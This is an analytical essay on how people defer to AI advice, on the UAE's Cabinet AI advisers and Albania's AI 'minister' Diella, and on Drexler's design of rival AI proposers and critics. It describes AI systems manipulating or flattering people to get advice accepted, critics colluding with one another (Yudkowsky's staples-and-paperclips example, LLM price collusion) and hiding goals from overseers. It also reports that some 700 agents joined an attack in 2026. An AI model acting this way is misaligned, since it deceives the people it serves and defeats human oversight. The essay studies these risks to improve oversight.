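The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) gave 3,793 British and American adults four scenarios designed to trigger common biases, such as the sunk-cost fallacy. Some had no AI, some could click for advice, some saw advice by default, and some saw advice that encouraged them to reflect. AI could reduce bias, but its effect depended on how the advice was offered and which bias was involved. Two disagreeing advisers might therefore help people more by showing where they differ than by each writing a confident essay.

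### Why people defer

People might follow AI advice because it is usually right, because checking it takes effort, or because it is persuasive. The remedy would differ in each case. The results of the trial of personal advice are consistent with all three explanations, because the trial did not separately vary the advice's accuracy, the effort needed to check it, or its persuasiveness.

If people defer to AI because it is usually right, they should stop once they learn that it isn't. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, reward and feedback only partly had this effect: participants who consulted the chatbot still gave its wrong answer 58% of the time. However, seven puzzles may be too few for people to unlearn trust they built up elsewhere, and participants who generally trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers.

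That trust has some basis. In *When AI Gives Advice* (December 2025), experts compared chatbot advice on well-being with the most popular advice on Reddit, and ranked the chatbots' advice higher overall and on effectiveness. But experts' approval of the advice is weaker evidence than evidence that people benefit from it, and Luettgau and colleagues found no lasting gain in well-being. Some of chatbots' appeal may also come from flattery. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a comparison by Cheng and colleagues in which advice from several models was more sycophantic than advice from people.

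Making advice harder to check seems to affect whether people can correct it more than whether they follow it. Shaw and Nave's second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. They followed the chatbot's wrong answers 72% of the time, compared with 75% for people without a time limit. Across all three experiments, though, people under time pressure who rejected a wrong answer were less likely to find the right one. Finding the right answer takes more work than doubting the one given. The reward in the third experiment made that work more worthwhile, but it was combined with feedback, so the separate effect of each is unknown.

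Hackenburg and colleagues provide the clearest evidence for persuasion, because they compared AI with people who were also trying to persuade, then removed the AI's advantage by slowing it down. Song and colleagues also found that social pressure worked even without extra arguments. *Tailored to you* describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues that varied how well an AI system justified its moral advice. People seldom adopted badly justified advice. They may have been checking the reasoning, which would be reassuring, or they may have responded only to how convincing it sounded.

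Sharma and colleagues raise another possibility, that many people want to defer. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a marriage may want to avoid making the decision more than they want a correct answer. Better tools for checking advice or a second adviser wouldn't change that.

### People who don't follow

Many people resist AI advice or barely use it. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants opened the chatbot at most once, and their accuracy didn't reliably depend on whether the chatbot was right. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first two experiments, 52% of the people who initially opposed a policy still didn't support it after talking with AI.

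Older research found more resistance. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2015 that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make a mistake, even when the algorithm is the better forecaster. Luettgau and colleagues saw no such aversion. The results may differ because aversion requires a visible error, and people rarely see one in a 20-minute conversation about a career. Mistaken advice to ask for a promotion, for example, is harder to spot than an arithmetic error.

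If people turn away from AI mainly when they catch it in a mistake, they will do so less often as systems improve and their mistakes become rarer and harder to recognise. Relying on such systems may usually be reasonable, but people would have little reason to notice if a reliable adviser began to steer them.

### From chatbots to superhuman systems

The percentages in these studies can't be assumed to hold for superhuman AI. The participants were mostly strangers to the AI and often had only a few pence or cents at stake. Someone with more at stake might take more care, and a government minister would have civil servants to help check the advice. GPT-4o, which both Luettgau and colleagues and Shaw and Nave used, was also well behind the best models by 2026.

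The explanations for why people defer to AI are a better guide to how they would treat a superhuman adviser than the percentages in these experiments. Such an adviser would be right more often and harder to check, so two of the three reasons to defer would grow stronger. It is less clear whether the third, persuasion, would too. If AI persuades mainly by supplying more claims than a person can, its advantage may level off once people are reading as fast as they can. A system that understood its listener better might persuade in other ways, and using personal details already made a small difference in the British trial.

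People in all these studies could refuse the advice, and Shaw and Nave's participants could do so just by typing a different number. They therefore had effective control in the strict sense, but the chatbot's wrong answers changed what they wanted to type. The chatbot had this influence without any formal powers, so removing an adviser's formal powers would not prevent it.

Limiting the speed and length of AI responses would do more, since those limits were enough to make AI about as persuasive as coached debaters. But competition would make such limits hard to keep, as it would with pauses for human approval, because whoever dropped them first would win more arguments.

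Shaw and Nave could also give their participants feedback, because they knew the answers. Superhuman advice would often lack this safeguard. Nobody knows the best way to run an economy over the next thirty years, and by the time the results are in it may be too late to change course. The nearest substitute for known answers is another AI system that makes different mistakes. But if two such systems were each wrong only 1% of the time, they would disagree on about 2% of yes-or-no questions. People would get very little practice at judging between them, and the questions they had to judge would probably be the hardest.

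## AI advisers and an AI minister in the UAE and Albania

The people in those experiments took advice about puzzles, politics and their own lives, but advice to ministers can affect millions of others. Two governments have recently given AI systems a role at the top of the state. Albania's prime minister announced an AI "minister" for public tenders in September 2025, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) launched 32 AI advisers for its Cabinet a year later. Neither government is using superhuman AI, but the two cases show that it is hard to tell how much authority an AI system has from its title.

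### The UAE's Cabinet AI Advisor

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, prime minister of the UAE and ruler of Dubai, announced the Cabinet AI Advisor on 2 September 2026 after chairing a Cabinet meeting. Khaleej Times' *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers to support government decision-making* (2026) describes 32 specialised assistants that analyse policies, legislation, strategies and government systems. They assess the likely impact of proposals, review global best practice and make recommendations. They also work with ministers 24 hours a day to follow up on decisions and their implementation.

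Yaser Alshehhi, an Emirati expert in AI strategy, told WAM (2026), the state news agency, that AI could help ministers see how a transport policy, for example, might also affect the economy, sustainability, infrastructure and society. A transport minister's own staff might not look for these effects, since other ministries deal with them.

Formally, the Advisor only makes recommendations and ministers decide. The same Cabinet meeting also approved a system for issuing decisions "within a governed framework", which may go further. It draws on the Advisor and on agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step. Khaleej Times says the system is meant to provide continuity of work and swift decisions, but doesn't explain how it operates. The system might draft a decision and wait for a minister to sign it. Or it might issue the decision unless a minister objects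 by a deadline, which would make it a directive AI. The two designs would usually produce the same result, but they would differ when a minister was ill or travelling and nobody looked at the draft. Keeping work going at such times may be the system's purpose.

The Advisor is part of a much larger plan. In April 2026, WAM reported that the UAE aims to shift 50% of government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years, "for more autonomous execution and decision-making". The target isn't measured in decisions, so it's hard to know how much authority would move to AI. Federal bodies completed more than 308 million digital transactions in a year through 1,633 services, according to *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026). The government could convert half of those services by automating some 800 routine ones, such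 as permit renewals, without AI making any decision important enough to concern a minister.

For applicants, though, a permit may matter more than Cabinet policy. A system that waited for an official before every renewal would save little time, so the AI will probably decide routine cases by default. Applicants it refuses will then need an official who can overturn the decision.

### Rejecting a recommendation

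Press reports of the launch give no information on who may reject a recommendation, whether a minister who does so must give reasons, or whether anyone keeps a record. Mohammed Alketbi, an expert in agentic AI, told WAM that the technology wouldn't replace ministers' judgement or accountability. Sultan AlRaeesi, an expert in AI policy, said that AI's growing role should come with clear frameworks for transparency, validation and accountability. Both were taking part in a national programme for experts, and their comments describe what they expect of the system, not its rules. Ministers can presumably reject a recommendation, but a lower-ranking official who receives a reminder from the Cabinet's system may feel less free to refuse.

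A record of rejected recommendations would help to show whether ministers have effective control, but, as with the housing officer's signatures, a count alone wouldn't be enough. The record would also need to include what the minister wanted instead and whether that happened, since a minister who rejects 20 recommendations out of 100 may have changed only the wording. Access to the record matters too, because if only the prime minister's office can read it, a minister might reject fewer recommendations for fear of seeming stubborn.

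The Advisor's follow-up work creates a less obvious problem, because the system that gave the advice may also select how the results are measured. Suppose an assistant recommends closing twelve small clinics because of their cost per patient, and the health minister keeps them open. If the same system tracks cost per patient when it reports on her decision six months later, she will appear to have been wrong, even if the clinics have saved lives in remote villages. She can insist on other measures, but only if she knows which ones the system used.

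With well-chosen measures, the follow-up could help ministers a lot, because they seldom get prompt feedback like that given to some of Shaw and Nave's participants. The government could keep this benefit by having an independent auditor choose the measures, so that the adviser doesn't set the criteria for judging its own work.

### Thirty-two assistants, perhaps one model

A minister with thirty-two AI advisers may still get only one opinion on a question about water law, because the advisers are specialists. They also all serve the same government, much as Asimov's four Machines all had one aim.

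It's unclear whether the Cabinet's assistants run on different models. A developer can make 32 specialists out of one model by giving each copy its own instructions and documents. The government's technology platform, FedAI, leaves either possibility open. In November 2026 the government announced FedAI's first 17 partner companies, including G42, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Oracle, IBM and Cohere, according to the newspaper Emarat Al Youm. A second report in the newspaper says federal bodies can use both commercial and open-source models through the platform. Neither report identifies the models behind the assistants, which the government launched almost three months before it announced the partners.

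FedAI could make it easy to give ministers a second opinion. Officials could run the same draft law past assistants built on two companies' models and examine where they differed. They could also insert a known mistake into a draft, such as a clause that contradicts an existing law, and see whether both assistants caught it.

The Cabinet can already compare the assistants' analysis with advice from a human body. According to WAM, the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews policies, laws and strategies from federal bodies and sends the Cabinet recommendations. The council's view will be a useful check on the assistants only if its members reach it before reading the assistants' analysis.

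### From chatbot to "minister"

Albania's Diella, named after the Albanian word for sun, began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's portal for online services. The government's web page on Diella, reproduced in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*, lists 972,000 interactions by September 2025 and 36,000 documents bearing its digital stamp.

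On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a member of his new cabinet. It would handle public tenders, through which the state chooses firms to build roads or supply hospitals. Tenders have long been a source of corruption in Albania. Rama promised they would be "100% incorruptible", according to Vox News' *DW: What happens to responsibility when power has no human face?* (2025). The Decoder's *Albania turns to AI in fight against corruption in public contracts* pointed out that it was unclear how much human oversight there would be.

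Taken literally, Rama's promise left no room for human oversight. An official who can overturn Diella's choice of firm can also take a bribe to do so. Ruling out such bribes completely would require the highest of the four degrees of authority, in which Diella would award the contract and no official could reverse its decision.

The legal documents were much more limited. President Bajram Begaj's decree of 12 September appointed Rama as prime minister, and his decree of 15 September appointed the other ministers. Both made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. In Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?*, the presidency explains that the first decree assigns a function to the prime minister. On the government's web page, Diella's mission is to make services more accessible, digitise documents and state processes, and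 bring AI into important sectors; the page does not mention tenders. Even so, Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama's new cabinet and virtual minister* reported that the decrees had created a "virtual ministry" whose AI minister would oversee procurement.

The new title also led to a lawsuit. Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice Diella uses, had agreed to appear as the assistant on e-Albania but says nobody asked her about portraying a minister. Tirana Times' *Albania's AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026) reports that she sued Rama, the Council of Ministers, a state-owned company and the national information agency, and asked the court to suspend Diella as minister until it ruled. The government called the suit meaningless but welcomed the chance to settle the matter in court. If Bisha wins, Diella may lose its face and voice, but the software would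 work just as well with another actor's.

### The Constitutional Court's ruling

Thirty-nine deputies of the opposition Democratic Party asked Albania's Constitutional Court to strike down the passages on Diella. They argued that the president had exceeded his powers by creating a new ministerial structure, and that the decrees broke the constitution's rules on appointing ministers. The court decided against them on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November.

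24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) reports that the court never examined the merits. The court can review general rules in the abstract, but these passages concerned only the prime minister and laid down no general rule. It can also settle disputes over which institution holds a power. A fifth of the deputies couldn't bring such a dispute because they hadn't identified any power of their own that the decrees infringed.

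The deputies also claimed that Diella didn't meet the requirements for a minister. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports the court's finding that the decrees hadn't made Diella a member of the Council of Ministers or any other constitutional official. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the judges, who call it an AI program with no legal capacity and no capacity to act independently, so the rules on who may be a minister don't apply to it. They also found that it isn't a ministry, because it has no organisation, property or legal responsibility of its own, and described it as a tool for processing data in public tenders.

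The deputies therefore lost partly because the court thought Diella had less of a minister's role than they had feared. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* stresses that the court didn't confirm that the appointment was constitutional. But the court didn't annul anything either, and according to Tv Klan's *Gjykata Kushtetuese publikon vendimin e arsyetuar për ministren virtuale “Diella”* (2026), Diella's appointment and operation remain in force.

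The court also set out limits for AI in public administration. A technological tool cannot "create, expand, transfer or replace" a power that the law gives to an official, and the official remains responsible for whatever the AI does. Institutions must provide human oversight and be able to suspend a system if there is a risk that someone has manipulated its data. Under these principles, Diella could advise on a tender but not award one. The court didn't need these remarks to reject the case, though, so a later government might dispute how far they bind it.

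Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They thought the court should have examined the merits, because a minister must be a physical person who bears political and legal responsibility. They also denied that presenting Diella as a minister was merely a political choice or a matter of image.

The dissenters have a good point about authority, whatever the legal merits. An official who overrules ordinary software is doing his job, but if he overrules a "minister" that the prime minister has called incorruptible, people may suspect that he took a bribe. Diella's recommendations could then be hard to refuse even though they have no legal force. The majority's rule that officials remain responsible might give them a reason to check the AI's work, but officials who will have to answer for a tender may instead feel safest doing what the AI recommended.

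### Authority on paper and in practice

There is little evidence of how any of these systems works in practice, apart from Diella's original job as a chatbot.

| AI system | Authority announced | Authority on paper | Evidence from practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE Cabinet AI Advisor | Recommends | Recommends, and ministers decide | None on how often ministers reject its advice |
| UAE system for issuing decisions | Supports decisions | Unclear: may wait for a signature or act unless someone objects | None |
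| UAE agentic services | "More autonomous" decisions | Unclear, but probably acts by default in routine cases | None on how often officials overturn its decisions |
| Diella on e-Albania | Helps people to use online services | The same | 972,000 interactions by September 2025 |
| Diella in public tenders | Handles tenders and makes them incorruptible | Processes data, and officials decide | None of a tender that it decided |

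A researcher could start to fill the gap for Albania with a single tender. They would need to know what Diella recommended, who signed the contract, and whether that person could have chosen another firm without Rama's approval. If officials had sometimes chosen a firm Diella didn't recommend and the choice had stood, that would be good evidence that Diella only advises.

### Who gains when an AI system gets an office

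Diella itself doesn't seem to have gained anything. It can't legally act independently, and there is no sign that it has aims of its own.

Rama is better placed to gain. The decrees make Diella his responsibility, and Diella used his speaking time to address parliament, as Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* describes. In Berlin in October 2025 he joked that Diella was his daughter and "very loyal to her father". Human ministers are often loyal too, but they can change their minds. If the prime minister pressed one to favour a friend's firm, that minister could refuse to sign, resign or go to a prosecutor. If software held the same powers, no minister could resist in these ways, and whoever could change the software would control the tenders.

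An AI system could also constrain a leader. Parliament might set the criteria for tenders by law, publish them, and require a public record of every change to the software. A prime minister who wanted to help a friend's firm would then have to do so publicly, whereas he might have persuaded a human minister in private. The court's demand for a clear and predictable legal framework supports this approach. But the current decrees make Rama responsible for running Diella without setting any criteria for its work.

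The people who build such a system could gain even more than the leader, because a small change to its criteria would affect every tender. Suppose the software scores each bid out of 100 for price and for experience, and price counts for 80% of the total. Firm A scores 100 for price and 60 for experience, for a total of 92. Firm B scores 85 and 100, for a total of 88, so firm A wins. If somebody lowers the weight on price to 60%, firm B wins by 91 to 84. A bribed official has to rig tenders one at a time, but this change would favour experienced, expensive firms in all of them, and each result would appear impartial because a machine produced it.

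Nobody has shown that anyone rigged Diella in this way, but there are reasons to want to know more about the people behind it. *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption* (2025), an Associated Press report carried by Courthouse News, says that Microsoft helped with the project. Imeri (2025), in *Albania's Diella*, notes that Rama gave few details of the language model behind it. Start Magazine's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI* mentions corruption investigations involving Diella's creators, and the journalist Katerina Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. These are accusations and investigations, not court findings. But moving tender decisions from officials to software does little to reduce corruption if the people who build the software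 are just as open to bribes.

The UAE has done more to avoid depending on one supplier. FedAI has 17 partners and can add new models, and Emarat Al Youm reports that the government can host open models itself. A company can't withdraw or quietly alter a model that the government runs on its own machines.

This protects the government from its suppliers, but it may also give the centre of government more power over the ministries. The minister of cabinet affairs, Mohammad Al Gergawi, heads the national committee for agentic AI, according to Emarat Al Youm. If his committee or the prime minister's office also writes the Advisor's instructions, it can influence the advice that every minister receives. It could also use the follow-up reports to monitor how each ministry carries out orders, where before it may have relied on the ministry's own account. Press reports of the launch don't identify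 who writes the instructions, so this is only a possibility.

Albanians have more ways to challenge Diella than people in the UAE have to challenge the Cabinet's assistants. Opposition deputies challenged Diella in the Constitutional Court, Bisha sued in another court, and voters can remove the prime minister, who is responsible for it. People in the UAE don't elect the Cabinet, so they would have to rely on ministers to notice and reject bad advice. Without a public record of rejections, they couldn't tell whether ministers were doing so.

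## Drexler's proposal: rival AI advisers and a human who decides

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) argues that people could use superhuman AI safely without trusting any one system. They would need many systems with different training, knowledge and roles, unlike the UAE's 32 assistants, which may all run on one model. Some of the systems would be rewarded for finding fault with the others, and people would have to make the final choice themselves.

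### Proposing, criticising and choosing

Drexler thinks nobody needs to build a single superhuman AI that makes a plan and carries it out, though most writers on the subject imagine one. His essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) divides large tasks into four jobs. AI models compete to propose plans. People choose a plan, advised by AI systems that compete to identify problems. Specialised agents carry out the plan in small steps. Other systems monitor budgets, deadlines and legal compliance and report to people, who can then revise the plan.

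Suppose a coastal town needs protection from floods. One AI system proposes building a sea wall, another restoring the marshes, and a third moving the lowest streets inland. Ten more look for hidden costs and dangers in each plan, and then the town council decides. Drexler points out that large human organisations already work much like this. They do things no individual could, without a genius in charge whom everyone has to trust.

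Drexler claims that a group of AI systems can give trustworthy answers even if no member is trustworthy. He doesn't claim that this would make AI safe in general, since the people who deploy it may be incompetent or malicious.

### Scoring advice so that persuasion doesn't pay

If developers reward an adviser for good results, it has a reason to manipulate people, because its advice produces results only if someone takes it. Suppose the sea wall is worth 60 points to the town, and the council has a 50% chance of building it after an honest description. The adviser's expected score is 30. If exaggerating the flood danger raises that chance to 90%, the expected score rises to 54, so training would favour exaggeration.

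Drexler would score the advice by how well things would go if the council took it. The adviser then gains nothing by exaggerating, because it gets 60 points either way. In practice, developers would have to average the results over the plans people accept, because a running total would still reward an adviser for getting more plans accepted.

Drexler admits that the market may undo this. If developers succeed by selling popular advice, the most appealing advice will win even when it is harmful, as sensational news does. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they had handed their judgement to a chatbot, which suggests that he is right to worry.

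### What makes collusion hard

Checks between AI systems are useless if the systems collude. Drexler's 2025 essay lists conditions that make collusion easier and opposite conditions that make it harder. The last column of the table below shows how these conditions apply to the town.

| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | What the town could do |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Hire ten critics instead of two |
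| Deals that survive a few refusals | Deals that fail if anyone refuses | Investigate a plan if even one critic objects |
| Similar histories and aims | Different histories and opposed aims | Reward critics for real flaws, whatever the council decides |
| Free communication | Few and narrow channels | Show critics the plan but not each other's messages |
| Repeated dealings that everyone can observe | One-off decisions that others can't see | Use a fresh copy of each critic for every plan |
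| Shared knowledge of all this | No shared knowledge | Keep the list of critics secret |

Repeated dealings matter because colluders need a way to repay favours and punish betrayal. A critic might overlook a flaw this month if the proposer will return the favour next month, but a fresh copy with no memory can't promise or collect favours.

Drexler also argues that developers would want most of these features anyway. People ask for several proposals to get a better one, hire critics to catch mistakes, and give specialists only the information they need. This argument was more plausible in 2019 than it is now. An adviser that remembers the town's earlier decisions is more useful than one that starts afresh, and agents that work together on a long project need to exchange messages. Developers may therefore, for convenience, give systems the memory and communication that make collusion easier.

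### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, thinks playing AI systems off against each other works only while they are fairly weak. In his essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), he expects that 20 superintelligences with different goals would "cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

The systems don't need to share goals to collude. Yudkowsky imagines an AI system that designs nanotechnology and secretly wants to turn the universe into staples. The system that checks its designs secretly wants paperclips. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its designs through. If both systems would otherwise get nothing, both gain from the deal.

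The AI systems might not even have to communicate. Each could work out what the other would agree to by reasoning about its code, or about the code it probably has. People can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code, so they can't tell whether its promises are binding and can't join such a deal. Yudkowsky offers a simpler version for readers who distrust this kind of reasoning. The designer hides in its design the code for a new AI system that would divide the universe between the designer and the checker. A superhuman checker would recognise this offer, which a human would miss.

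If Yudkowsky is right, several of Drexler's obstacles to collusion would fail. The two systems would collude despite having opposed aims, no channel of their own and no past dealings. A large number of checkers would remain an obstacle, because the designer would have to satisfy every one that could expose it.

### Where they disagree

The staple maximiser can be bribed because it can always use more resources. Drexler has in mind systems trained for bounded tasks, such as finding flaws in a plan. A critic whose only goal was to find flaws would have no use for half the universe. But Yudkowsky argues that nobody knows what goes on inside these systems, and that a clever one can behave well to deceive people. A system that looks like a dedicated critic might have a different, hidden goal.

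Drexler's design can tolerate some critics like that. If even one of the ten has no hidden ambition, it may expose the deal. The design fails if training gives all ten such an ambition, which is more likely if developers train their systems in similar ways.

Yudkowsky and Drexler also disagree about what AI systems could know about one another. Rival companies keep their models secret, and a critic that sees only a plan may not know which system wrote it. Yudkowsky thinks good guesses would be enough for the systems to collude. Drexler replies, in a footnote about the worst case, that systems able to infer so much would also infer that some of the others were adversaries with different information, and that collusion was therefore risky. This would deter a system only if it had something to lose. A system that expects people to replace it next month anyway might take the risk.

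Neither Drexler nor Yudkowsky has proved his case. Drexler quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who said in 2015 that the argument for robust collusion rested on many unstated assumptions. Yudkowsky's example of staples and paperclips makes some of them explicit, but it doesn't prove the argument. Drexler bases his conditions on what generally helps or hinders colluders, and he doesn't show how many of them a design would need. Since a mistake could be catastrophic and irreversible, it seems fair to put more of the burden of proof on whoever wants to rely on the scheme.

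A middle view is that large, varied and carefully designed groups may resist collusion, while a contest between two superhuman systems probably won't. In a two-system debate, each system has only one other to win over and knows that only that one could expose it. In a group of ten, a system that proposes a design must satisfy critics it may know nothing about. On this view, debate between two AI systems, which researchers have studied far more than large groups, may be among the first of these schemes to fail as AI improves.

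### Ten advisers

Suppose the proposer of the sea wall plan manipulates the town by hiding that only the proposer's software could ever run the pumps, so the town could never replace it. Each of ten critics has only a 30% chance of exposing this. If their chances are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so at least one would expose it about 97% of the time.

Now suppose that in 20% of cases all ten stay silent for a shared reason, such as a secret deal or a gap in the training data they all learned from. The probability that nobody speaks up becomes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7¹⁰, or about 22%.

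| Number of critics | All silent if independent | All silent with a 20% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 76% |
| 5 | 17% | 33% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 22.3% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 20.1% |

Doubling the critics from ten to twenty hardly helps if a shared cause can silence them all. Halving the chance of that cause to 10% would help much more, since all ten would then be silent in about 13% of cases. The town should therefore spend its money on critics that differ from the ones it has, even if each is a bit worse.

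The council could estimate these figures by planting flaws in the plans it submitted and counting how often all the critics missed one. But people could plant only the flaws they could think of, and a superhuman critic might recognise the test.

If each critic wrongly accuses an honest plan 5% of the time, ten independent critics will together accuse about 40% of honest plans. If one plan in ten is manipulative, only about a fifth of the accused plans will be manipulative. If the council waited until two critics objected, it would wrongly accuse only 9% of honest plans and still catch 85% of manipulative ones. But a conspiracy could then survive one honest critic, so Drexler's claim that a single defector can break up a conspiracy holds only if somebody takes a lone accuser seriously.

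### Different companies, same mistakes

Critics bought from several companies are less independent than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three wrong options. In a separate collection of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for guessing.

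Models from the same company were more alike, but the more accurate models made similar mistakes even when their companies and designs differed. This is a problem for the town, which would want to hire the most accurate critics. Hiring both a model from Google and one from the company Writer, for example, would have given the council almost no variety, because the two gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between them.

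Guessing is a low bar for comparison, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and even unrelated models would tend to pick them. Shared errors would mislead the council whether they came from similarities between the models or from the plausibility of the wrong answers.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would be turned down by all 20. When each firm used a randomly chosen AI model to do the ranking, about 20% got no interview. Some of them were presumably unsuitable, so shared error doesn't explain all of these rejections. But as with the ten critics, an applicant who has failed with several firms gains little by trying another whose model judges much as theirs did.

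The same researchers had models grade one another's answers. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from its own company, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. It also underrated more accurate models. When an AI critic reviews a plan, it is therefore most likely to miss the mistakes it would have made itself.

Forecasts are closer to the advice a council needs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research typically found among human forecasters. Averaging three equally accurate, unbiased forecasts whose errors have correlation *r* reduces the expected squared error to (1 + 2*r*)/3 of a single forecast's. That is a 53% reduction when *r* is 0.2, but only 15% when *r* is 0.77. Some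 of the models' correlation is unavoidable, because an event that surprises everyone makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The gap between AI and people may therefore be smaller on questions of equal difficulty.

Town councils may be able to choose critics by comparing how the models write, which could be a better guide than brand. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared the writing of 38 models using file compression. If two texts share patterns, a compression program can store them in less space together than separately. The researchers adjusted for how often each character appeared, then checked whether models that wrote differently also failed differently on ten unrelated tests.

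Pairs that wrote more alike were moderately more likely to fail together. On a scale where 0 means no more shared failure than chance and 1 is the maximum, the pairs that wrote most alike scored 0.167 and the least alike scored 0.086. Sorting the pairs by how similar their answers were in *meaning* made no difference. But even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance, and exam questions can only show honest mistakes, not deliberate silence.

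The small number of developers limits how many independent critics the town could have. The 20 models that Kim and colleagues used to rate job applicants came from five companies. If four of the town's ten critics came from one company, an error in its training or an instruction from its management could keep all four from raising an objection. Even fewer companies develop frontier models, and by Epoch AI's count they are all American, so a single government might be able to pressure the developers of all the best critics.

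### Can people judge a dispute between AI systems?

When AI critics disagree, a human less capable than they are has to decide who is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie.

Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Judges answered questions about a story they hadn't read, after two AI systems that had read it argued for different answers. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and weaker AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. This is encouraging because Hackenburg and colleagues found that people are poor at noticing an AI system's falsehoods. Khan's results suggest that persuasive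 AI systems can help people find the truth when another system argues against them.

But the story may have made the task unusually easy, because debaters could quote from it and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of questions, with AI systems as judges. The judges did better with debate than when they listened to a single AI system defend a randomly assigned answer. They also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judges couldn't see, but that comparison gave mixed results on other questions.

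Later work tested debate on claims people already had opinions about. Rahman and colleagues, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after two AI systems argued opposite sides than after consulting one. People who already held mainstream beliefs improved more than sceptics did.

The town's problem is harder than the tasks in these experiments. No text shows how a sea wall will perform over fifty years, and the council might have to follow an argument about hydraulics that takes an engineer weeks to check. The debaters also had no chance to collude, because the researchers assigned them opposing sides and rewarded them only for arguing those sides. The experiments therefore measure how much people can learn from AI systems that are actually competing.

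### Collusion without an agreement

Software that sets prices provides better evidence of collusion. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues put simple learning programs in a simulated market. The programs couldn't communicate and had no instructions to collude, but they learned to keep prices above the competitive level. If one undercut the others, the rest punished it by cutting their own prices, then gradually raised them again.

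More sellers reduced the problem but did not remove it. Two sellers captured about 85% of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made, three captured about 64%, and four still captured more than half.

Language models can do something similar without long practice in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer let agents built on GPT-4 set prices, and they soon settled on high ones. The agents' instructions didn't mention collusion, and small changes in the wording affected how high the prices went.

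These markets had almost all the conditions that Drexler lists as making collusion easier. The sellers were few and alike, they dealt with each other repeatedly, and each could see the others' prices. The results support his account of when collusion happens and show that it doesn't require superhuman ability or a secret message. If the town's critics could see which plans the others had objected to, they might also learn to criticize one another less.

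According to the research organisation METR, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined a single attack on another company in July 2026. The agents all belonged to one developer and were not rivals. Having many agents is evidently little protection when they have so much in common.

### What is left for the person who decides

Even if the critics stay honest, rivals might gain an advantage by letting AI decide without waiting for people. Drexler thinks this pressure is strong only where decisions must be made in seconds, as in missile defence or high-speed trading. Strategy changes more slowly, and the United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades even though it provides for an immediate counterstrike. A council could similarly approve rules for the pumps in advance and let software run them during a storm.

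Drexler also argues that an AI system able to make excellent decisions could instead offer people excellent options. A leader in a hurry could scan the list and choose by instinct. Drexler expects leaders to keep the authority to choose unless someone more powerful takes it from them.

The people deciding would keep formal control, but their effective control would depend on who wrote the list of options. Suppose a town council can choose between flood plans based on walls, marshes or new streets, but all three put the drains under software that no human engineer could maintain. The council will depend on AI whichever plan it picks. To avoid this, it would have to notice what the plans had in common and be able to ask for another. Rival proposers help because one of them could win the contract by offering a plan that the town's own engineers could run, but they would have that incentive only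 if the council said it cared about this.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires someone or something to observe the situation, decide what to do and act. In Drexler's design, people set the goals and make the decisions, while AI systems do most of the observing and acting. Chin and colleagues note that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. This could happen if all ten critics rely on the same mistaken estimate of how fast the sea is rising. The council may weigh every objection, choose the best plan on the list and still build a wall two metres too low.

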